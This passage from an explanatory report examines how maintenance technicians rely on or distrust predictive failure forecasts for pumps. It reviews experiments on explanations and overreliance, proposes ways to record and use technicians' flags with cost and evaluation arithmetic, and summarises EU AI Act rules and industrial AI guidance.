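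Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to whether people think the method is too simple for the job, regardless of how complex it is. People who thought it too simple gave the advice less weight. Those who thought it too complex gave the advice about as much weight as those who thought it appropriate, a pattern the researchers call a plateau curve.

Their second experiment suggests a remedy. It began by telling participants that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which makes an average an obviously reasonable method. Learning about the average then made no significant difference to how much weight people gave the advice. This experiment ran 16 months after the other one and used a different complex algorithm, so the comparison is less clean than random assignment would have made it. The remedy is still easy to copy. A plant that uses a readable scorecard for its pumps could show technicians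 why three lines are enough, for instance by comparing the scorecard's past forecasts with those of a more complex model.

In all of these experiments, the algorithm had the best answer available and participants had no private information, so relying on it less could only make decisions worse. But a technician who distrusts the pump's scorecard because it seems too simple would happen to be right about the wet pump. The online sample was also unusually attentive, since 626 of the 1,322 people who agreed to take part failed the comprehension questions on their first attempt and had to leave.

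### Overlooking a strange case

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats, nearly all with help from a model whose advice was sometimes badly wrong. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. Some people saw the model as a black box, while others saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version of the model used only those two facts, and another used all eight.

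The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, because it does not account for how little a one-bedroom flat gains from a third bathroom. People who had seen the formula corrected the model's price less than people who had not, even though they could see how it valued bathrooms.

The formula helped people predict the model's output, at least when it used only two facts. But on ordinary flats, where the model was usually more accurate than its users, people with the short formula followed the model's estimates no more closely than people with an eight-fact black box. Most of them would have done better to accept the estimates unchanged.

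Results were more mixed for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with the formula priced it less accurately than people without it, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their prices were from the model's. The most accurate prices for this flat came from a comparison group that had no model, but that group was less accurate than the others on ordinary flats.

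Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. With so many numbers on the screen, people may have paid too little attention to the flat. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just considered, may have added to the problem. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own price. Those who saw the short formula guessed the estimate accurately, so they started from a figure that was far too high. Those with a black-box model guessed lower because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

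The later experiments tested these ideas by changing what people did or saw before they gave a price:

| Experiment | People compared | Procedure | Did people with the formula correct the three-bathroom flat less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Guess the model's estimate, see it, then give a price | Yes |
| 2 | 598 | The same, with prices ten times lower | Yes |
| 3 | 802 | Price every flat before learning about the model, then revise | No significant difference |
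| 4, no warning | 397 | See the model's estimate, then give a price | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A line of red text above the flat's details warned that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and the disadvantage disappeared for this flat. For an even stranger flat, with the same rooms in 350 square feet, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10), but a smaller disadvantage may have remained.

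This is good evidence for the warning's effect, because the researchers assigned the warning at random. It is weaker evidence for overload, which they inferred from the prices people gave without recording where anyone looked. The warning drew attention to the problem but also instructed people to take the layout into account.

A similar warning might work for the wet pump. The flat's features are each plausible alone and strange only in combination. So are heavy vibration and a cool bearing, since a worn bearing usually heats up. Software that checks one reading at a time would miss the combination, while the message "high vibration with a cool bearing is unusual" would give the technician a reason to inspect the housing. However, the gritty pump has the same readings, so the message would appear there too, and the technician would look for water on the bearing when the trouble is sand in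 the strainer.

The software also has to keep such messages rare. The car maker's operators had to walk to so many false alarms that they began pooling them. A red line on every pump would soon lose its effect.

The 24-cell table in the redrawn pump display could overload people. In the first two pricing experiments, people who saw all eight terms of the formula did worst at predicting the model's output, at following it and at pricing ordinary flats, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. They suggest hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them, but did not test this. The pump's screen could open with the recommendation, the sentence about the cool bearing and the two questions, and show the table only when someone presses a button.

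The participants were laypeople pricing flats, and a maintenance technician who reads the same kind of display every day may cope better with the numbers. But the technician's problem is harder in one respect, because the participants could see the flat's layout on the screen, while the technician has to notice the leaking gutter on the wall.

### Taking an explanation as a sign of competence

A person can follow a wrong recommendation without relying too much on the model, because the recommendation may have been the best guess at the time. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) therefore calculated how much reliance was reasonable given what people already believed and the information they had. Suppose a technician estimates a pump's risk of failure at 12% before seeing the model's estimate of 6%, and their track records justify a final estimate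 of 9%. If the technician settles on 7% and leaves the pump running, that is overreliance, even if the pump doesn't fail.

Skirzynski and colleagues found that a readable model can lead to more reliance than is justified by this standard. The amount of excess reliance varied between models that most people would consider equally readable. A plant therefore can't assume that a short scorecard is safe, and would have to test the one it plans to use.

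People may treat a description of a model as evidence of its quality. That would explain both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from the forecasting experiment, where people who learned about the average relied on it too little. An average sounds too crude to follow, while a neural network sounds impressive. People who read about the network rated their understanding at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for those who read about the average, yet they gave the same forecasts far more weight. The extra weight was useful because the forecasts happened to be good. Similarly, an explanation written for the wrong week raised the confidence of Lukassen and colleagues' simulated readers almost as much as the right one did.

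In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students to make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI's advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

If all mistakes cost the same, these figures favour explanations whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, because 4.6/(4.3 + 4.6) = 0.517. Pumps are different because their mistakes have such unequal costs. Suppose the model recommends waiting, and an explanation changes technicians' decisions as much as it changed the students'. On a pump that would have survived, it prevents 4.3% of a needless $4,000 service, which is worth $172. On a pump that is about to fail, it adds a 4.6% chance of losing $46,000, which costs $2,116. The expected benefit is

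(1 − risk) × $172 − risk × $2,116

At the forecast risk of 6%, the explanation gains the plant about $35 per pump. At 10%, the technician's estimate for the wet pump, it loses about $57. It breaks even at 7.5%, close to the 8% threshold for servicing. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model helps when the model is right to recommend waiting and does harm when it isn't. An explanation can help with the wet pump only if it leads technicians to disagree with the model more about that pump and less about others.

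Khanna and colleagues tested students reading cases. A technician who can see a wet bearing has a reason to disagree with the AI that those students may have lacked. As in the X-ray experiment, though, average accuracy could hide the harm. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the students' average accuracy would rise by about 3.4 points even though the explanations made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

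### The record of people working with models

These experiments fit the broader pattern found in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was stronger than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Showing people an explanation made no significant difference to these results, much as in the hydraulics experiment with engineering students.

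A plant has both situations at once. The model may be better than the technician across a thousand pumps but worse on the one under the gutter. An average over a thousand decisions would hide that case. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to expect little from explanations on routine forecasts, but it can't show whether they help with local conditions.

In a field experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool that decided which products to stock. The overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products in their growth stage, which gives a clue about where human judgment helps.

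A likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to demand that is still rising, and merchants can know why it is rising. A pump with a new type of seal, or one that has just moved to a different process, poses a similar problem because the model has few comparable cases. The experiment concerned stock decisions and didn't test explanations, but its results are evidence against both banning overrides and letting every technician override the model on every pump.

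### Looking at the machine before the forecast

Asking people to decide before they see the advice should make them examine the case for themselves. The third flat-pricing experiment is encouraging, since people who had already priced every flat corrected the model's mistakes equally well whether or not they saw its formula. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked everyone in that experiment to price the flats first, and they also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price. Nobody has directly compared pricing these flats before and after seeing the model's advice, so part of the improvement may have come from dropping the guess.

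Committing to a number first can also make people less willing to accept a better one. Participants in the demand-forecasting experiment made their own forecasts before they saw the algorithm's. Those who knew nothing about its method moved only about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast, although it was much more accurate. The experiment had no group who saw the algorithm's forecast first, so it doesn't show how much of their reluctance came from having already made their own.

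Before seeing the forecast and its factors, a technician could write down observations, such as "water dripping on the housing, strainer clean, bearing sounds rough", instead of a risk estimate, to avoid anchoring on a number. Observations recorded at that point can't have been invented to explain a row of the display, so this partly protects against overconfident troubleshooting. The technician could still follow the guidance from the demand experiment, which was to depart from the forecast only on the basis of private information.

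This order would work well for the sand in the strainer, which a technician would notice during an ordinary inspection. It might work less well for the gutter, because a few drips on a pump housing may not seem worth writing down until the display shows that the model took four points off for a cool bearing. The technician should therefore be able to add to the notes after seeing it. None of the experiments here tested notes of this kind.

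### Explaining the difference from what the person expected

Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested another remedy with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs. Compared with ordinary explanations, which justify only the AI's choice, these explanations improved people's own decision-making skills without making their assisted decisions less accurate.

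For the third pump, where the technician hears a rough bearing, such an explanation could work very well: "You may expect a service because the bearing sounds rough. The forecast already includes high vibration, which adds about 5 points." This directly addresses the double counting. Gentile's hydraulics experiment gives some further support, since contrastive explanations helped people tell correct estimates from incorrect ones.

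The same contrastive technique could do harm at the wet pump. The explanation might continue, "but the bearing is running cool, which lowers the risk by about 4 points", and the technician might then skip a service that the pump needs. Contrastive explanations are built on the assumption that when the person and the model differ, the person is mistaken. Buçinca and colleagues' results concern what people learn from such explanations, and do not show how people would use a fact that the AI lacks. A safer wording for the pump would include a question about the reading: "The model's risk estimate is lower than yours mainly because the bearing is cool. Do you know of another reason the bearing might be cool?"

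### Explaining only some of the recommendations

A plant could also reduce the harm by showing fewer explanations. But if it explained only the recommendations in which the model is most confident, it would still explain the one for the wet pump, because the misleading temperature adds to the model's confidence. The medical students' results seem to favor this approach because agreeing with the model is usually right when its confidence is high.

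It makes more sense to show factor tables only for pumps where a technician could change the recommendation. The rerun column in the redrawn display shows whether removing any one reading would reverse it. If a pump's risk is 1% and stays below 3% whichever reading the software removes, the technician has nothing to correct, and a factor table only adds numbers to dispute. If 30 of a plant's 200 pumps have a reading that could reverse the decision, technicians can study 30 tables properly instead of skimming 200.

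This rule is also untested, and it has a weakness that follows from Guo and Spiess's work on readers who learn from omissions. Technicians who notice that tables appear only on doubtful recommendations may take a missing table to mean that the forecast is safe. That would be a mistake for any pump with a local condition outside the model's inputs, such as sand, because removing a reading can't reveal that condition's effect. The plant would still need to show the input list and the question about anything unusual on all 200.

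## What should a plant do with a technician's flag, and how can it tell whether flags help?

The pump display shows a question about whether anything other than the bearing's condition could be keeping it cool, and the technician types "gutter leaking onto housing". This answer is a flag, a technician's report of a local condition that makes the recommendation doubtful. The flag helps the pump only if someone acts on it before the bearing fails, and it can help the next forecast only if the plant records it in a form that software can use, rather than in a remarks field that nobody reads.

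### What to write down

A short form is enough for the wet pump:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine and time | Pump 7, Thursday 09:40 |
| Condition | Water from a leaking gutter is dripping on the bearing housing |
| Evidence | Covered the housing for an hour; temperature rose from 41 °C to 54 °C |
| Reading affected | Bearing temperature |
| Effect on the forecast | Makes it too low |
| Ends when | Someone repairs the gutter; check again in 14 days |

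The software can fill in the first row, and the technician can choose the reading and the direction from menus. For the gritty pump, the affected reading would be "none".

The last row is easy to forget. If the flag never expires, the software will keep ignoring the bearing temperature after the gutter is dry. The forecast would then stay near 11% even if a healthy bearing was running cool, and the plant would pay for services the pump didn't need.

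### Who decides, and what happens today

Without the misleading temperature, the forecast is 11%, so the pump needs a service and the planner books the first free crew. If that crew can't come until Monday, the technician can divert the drip with a sheet of plastic and take a vibration reading each morning until then. Someone should also look at the other pumps under the same gutter. A flag about sand should go to everyone who looks after a pump on the same water main.

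Because a missed failure costs far more than a needless service, it would make sense for the plant to let technicians request a service on their own authority but require a reliability engineer's agreement before anyone cancels one. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline had a similar rule for closing high-risk cases.

### Override the forecast or correct it?

The simplest system gives the technician a button marked "service anyway". This free override is quick, and it works for conditions that nobody anticipated. But it leaves the technician to judge the whole risk, and people who overrode formulas in earlier studies usually did so too often. It also records the decision but not the fact that prompted it.

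The plant can instead ask the technician for the fact and let the model combine it with everything else, so the technician doesn't have to estimate a probability. The wet pump's technician has measured 54 °C with the housing covered, so the software can replace 41 with 54 and run the model again. The same method works for the overhaul that the crew logged but never did. The technician replaces 900 hours with 9,000.

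*User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration* (Li, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader version of this idea, which Isaac Lage and others had proposed earlier. A model normally uses the same inputs for every case, but in this version the software also prompts each user for a few values that may matter in that user's case. The method assumes that people know relevant facts about a case but may not know what those facts imply for the prediction, which describes the technician under the gutter well.

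In one of their two online studies, 41 people suggested what a salary model should know about them besides their age, education, experience and job sector. The suggestions formed 61 clusters, including benefits and industry certifications, which suggests that a form should not try to list every local condition. In the other, 58 people entered 22 facts about their health and chose the five they would most want a model to use. They found entering all 22 hard work. Although they felt confident in their own choices, most preferred to let a computer choose the questions. A pump display should therefore ask one or two questions chosen for that pump and leave a blank line for anything else.

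Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether the extra facts improve predictions. Their participants also answered questions about themselves, whereas a technician reports on a machine. They cite an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova in which people supplied facts about someone else, a student whose grade a model was predicting. People were more willing to use the model when they could edit its output than when they could edit its inputs. Technicians may likewise resent a form that takes their observation and returns a decision they disagree with.

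### Asking for an adjustment

The plant needs to ask a different question about the sand, because the model has no input for it. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) recommend asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information only they have, rather than asking for a full estimate (here, of the pump's risk) and feeding that into the forecast. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

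Suppose a technician who estimates the whole risk is typically wrong by four percentage points about what the sensor readings imply and by three points about the sand. If the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is typically √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The software can learn what technicians usually say about such readings and subtract it, but it can't subtract one technician's one-off error. If the plant asks only about the sand, the four-point error stays out of the forecast, leaving only the technician's three-point error about the sand.

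The benefit would be small if the technician read the sensors well but knew little about how sand affects a pump. If the typical error were one point for reading the sensors and six points for judging the effect of sand, the full estimate would be off by about 6.1 points and the adjustment by 6.

The plant can also learn how much to trust these adjustments:

new forecast = model's forecast + b × technician's adjustment

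If technicians have added five percentage points on average, and those pumps failed three points more often than the model forecast, then b, the fraction of a technician's adjustment that is added to the forecast, should be 0.6. A technician who adds five points for sand would then raise the 6% forecast to 9%, which is still enough for a service. The question should ask for an adjustment "for anything these four readings don't already reflect", so that a technician who hears a rough bearing, which the readings already reflect, answers zero.

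The plant can still keep the override button for urgent or unforeseen cases, ask for a reason, and store the corrected forecast next to the decision. After a year, it can check whether the corrected forecast or the decision was right more often.

### When the same flag keeps coming back

The leaking gutter should never become a model input, because a repair will end the problem. Sand that reaches many pumps for months is a better candidate.

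Engineers already shape a model's inputs in Zephyr, an MIT software framework for predicting wind turbine failures. *Enhancing a Data-Centric Framework for Predictive Maintenance of Wind Turbines* (Pan, 2025) describes how Zephyr links sensor signals with alarms, stoppages, work orders and maintenance notifications. Engineers who know the turbines can define which past events count as failures and help decide what the software should calculate from the records. They do this before training, so their knowledge affects every later forecast instead of one decision. Pan's example predicts premature brake-pad wear from the records of 70 turbines.

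Pan reports that case studies with data from the energy company Iberdrola showed the framework's potential, but also that it was awkward to use, because engineers had to manage intermediate results themselves and use other software to finish the job. Pan's thesis mostly addresses this awkwardness. The group that judged the framework favourably also built it.

Zephyr's data rules show what a flag needs to become a model input. Each work order must include the turbine's code, a work order number, and start and end dates. Each training example also has a cutoff time, and the model may not use data from after it. This would exclude a flag written on Wednesday about a pump that failed on Tuesday. If the training data included such flags, the model would seem to predict failures when it was using reports that technicians wrote because the failures had already happened.

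Training a model to account for sand requires records from pumps with clean water as well as pumps with sand. Flags don't provide the clean-water records, because technicians write them only when something is wrong. A plant could begin by adding a box to the ordinary inspection sheet, "sand in strainer: yes/no", and having crews fill it in for every pump.

If sand raises the risk of failure from 6% to 11%, analysts would need about 490 monthly records from gritty pumps and as many from clean ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and nobody could service those pumps in the meantime. Few plants could accept that. They could instead pool records with other sites, or let engineers set a provisional rule, such as doubling the estimated odds of failure for gritty pumps, and revise it later.

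A water-quality sensor could replace the tick box once staff believe that sand matters. Servicing a pump with an 11% risk saves an average of $1,500, so a $6,000 sensor on a shared main would pay for itself after revealing four gritty pumps that technicians would have missed. Once the sensor is working, the plant should remove the sand question from the display and add water quality to the input list. Otherwise, technicians will keep adjusting for sand when the model already includes it.

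### Do flags pay for themselves?

Consider 1,000 recommendations to wait, 40 of which hide a serious local condition. Technicians flag 60 pumps:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious local condition | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| No serious condition | 35 | 925 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Of the 60 flags, 25 are right, a precision of 42%. They catch 25 of the 40 serious conditions, a recall of 63%. The flags can still be worthwhile given the costs, even though most of them are wrong.

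Say that a serious condition means a 30% risk of failure and that the other pumps have the usual 6%. Servicing a pump with a serious condition avoids an expected loss of $15,000 for $4,000, a gain of $11,000. Servicing one of the others avoids $3,000 for the same price, a loss of $1,000. If the plant services every flagged pump,

25 × $11,000 − 35 × $1,000 = $240,000

This gain depends on the technicians' knowledge, because servicing extra pumps without it would lose money. If the plant serviced 60 of the 1,000 pumps at random, it would find only 2.4 serious conditions on average and lose about $31,000. Servicing all 1,000 would lose $520,000.

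At these prices, false flags can outnumber correct ones by 11 to one before the flags lose money. The 30% figure deserves more suspicion, because it is the hardest to measure. Here is the same calculation with other values:

| Failure risk with a serious condition | Gain from each correct flag | Net result of 60 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $11,000 | +$240,000 |
| 20% | $6,000 | +$115,000 |
| 12% | $2,000 | +$15,000 |
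| 10% | $1,000 | −$10,000 |

The flags break even at a risk of 10.8%. The wet pump's risk is 11%, so if every serious condition were only as dangerous as its drip, the 60 flags together would earn the plant just $2,500.

A quick check before each service makes the value of the flags depend much less on this assumption. If a second person can check a flag for $200 and always tells real conditions from false ones, the plant spends $12,000 on checks and avoids losing $35,000 on needless services. The net gain rises from $240,000 to $263,000, and in the 11% case it rises from $2,500 to $25,500. But the checker has to be accurate. When serious conditions carry a 30% risk, wrongly dismissing three of the 25 correct flags costs the plant $33,000, more than the $23,000 the checks save after their own cost.

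### The failures that nobody sees

A plant can't simply look up these numbers in its records, because each service hides whether the pump would have failed without it.

This can make good flags look useless. About 16% of the 60 flagged pumps would fail if the plant left them running. If the plant services all 60 and the services work, none of those pumps fails, while about 60 of the 940 pumps without flags do, or 6.4%. An analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that technicians flag the safest pumps.

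A model retrained on these records could make the same mistake. The wet pumps would appear in the data as cool, vibrating pumps that survived, so the model might give a cool bearing even more weight as a sign of health. Analysts should therefore mark a pump's outcome as unknown, not as a survival, from the date of an early service.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a test of whether people have information that an algorithm lacks, using cases that look the same to the algorithm. A plant could compare how often flagged and unflagged pumps with nearly identical readings fail, but it can't see whether a pump that was serviced early would have failed.

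Removed parts can supply some of the missing evidence. When the crew replaces a bearing, an inspector can grade its wear on a fixed scale without knowing whether the pump was flagged. Any used bearing has some wear, so the plant also needs bearings for comparison. Good candidates come from unflagged pumps with similar forecasts that the crew serviced for an unrelated reason, such as a planned line shutdown. Heavy wear doesn't prove that a bearing would have failed within 30 days, but if bearings from flagged pumps are consistently more worn, the flags contain real information.

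Recall is harder to measure because nobody has counted the serious conditions that technicians missed. The plant could send inspectors to a random tenth of the 940 pumps without flags, but they would probably find only one or two of the 15 missed conditions. If they found one, the plant would estimate that technicians missed ten in all, for a recall of 71%. If they found three, it would estimate 30 missed, for a recall of 45%. The plant would have to repeat these checks for several years to get a firm figure.

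### Introducing the display in stages

None of these checks shows whether the display caused the flags, because the technician might have reported the gutter anyway. To find out, a company can introduce the display in stages, choosing at random which pump halls get it first. Analysts then compare halls with and without it over the same months, so a cold winter or a busy season affects both groups. They can count total failures and services in each hall, so they don't have to guess what would have happened to any particular pump.

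This design needs a lot of pumps. In the example, acting on the flags reduces failures from about 70 to 60 per 1,000 recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, the company would need roughly 10,000 recommendations with the flags and another 10,000 without. A plant that makes one recommendation a month for each of 200 pumps would take more than eight years to make that many.

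Counting confirmed conditions is faster. If technicians find 15 per 1,000 pumps without the display and 25 with it, about 3,100 recommendations in each group would be enough. Collecting them would take the same plant two and a half years, or a company with ten such plants a few months. Whoever confirms the conditions should not know which halls have the display. These estimates treat every forecast as independent, but the same pumps and technicians recur each month, so a real test would probably need more recommendations.

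### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these arrangements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and limits, and any known circumstances that could create risks. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe the input data and any features that help explain the output. A list of inputs would partly meet these requirements, but the article doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation, such as factor displays.

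Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A "service anyway" button would help meet this requirement. Neither article requires a plant to ask technicians what they know about a machine or to learn from their flags.

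The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. Or it may have one of the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A forecast that helps an ordinary factory avoid expensive repairs to a cooling-water pump would normally fit neither description.

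Several of the European Commission's draft examples are close to maintenance:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of infrastructure maintenance, as one precaution among several | No | The infrastructure can operate safely without them |
| Forecasts of maintenance on gas pipelines | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| AI pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
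| AI control of fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and equipment |

The examples don't exempt all predictive maintenance. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft treats detecting maintenance needs as a safety function when neglecting them could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity. Whether a system is exempt seems to depend on what else protects the site. If a heating company removed its independent pressure alarms and relied on the model's forecasts, it could no longer use the reason given for gas pipelines. For these infrastructure uses, the operator's government must also have designated it a critical entity.

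Having a technician approve each recommendation doesn't change the classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the draft guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

The draft appeared in May 2026, and in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act itself. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient don't meet that test. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its intended purpose.

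The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, though The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that it left the core requirements unchanged:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of a listed use, such as water or gas supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as a regulated product or its safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk, already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
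| High-risk, already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Parliament and Council have moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore not need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine. This change matters much more for a model that stops a press when a guard is about to fail than for one that schedules a bearing change.

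Whatever the cooling-water pump's classification, companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking account of their training and the setting. The amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Teaching technicians what data the model receives, and when a reading might lead to a wrong recommendation, would be a sensible way to comply.

### Guidance for industrial sites

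Plants outside the EU, and those whose models aren't high-risk, can turn to official advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and names predictive maintenance as one use of AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes.

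It advises operators to understand the technology, check that they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. Several of the risks it lists also appear in the pump case. Changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, and false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. If a model's reasoning is hard to follow, staff may take longer to diagnose and correct its errors.

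CISA and its partners also warn that regulators may require a record of how AI contributed to decisions, which can be hard to produce. A plant that stores each forecast with the technician's flag, the corrected forecast and the name of whoever decided would already have much of that record.

Their warning about dependency is the most relevant to local conditions. Operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without AI. A plant could create this problem by cutting inspection rounds for pumps with low forecasts to save effort or money. The wet pump had a low forecast, and the technician found the leak only by going to look at the pump.
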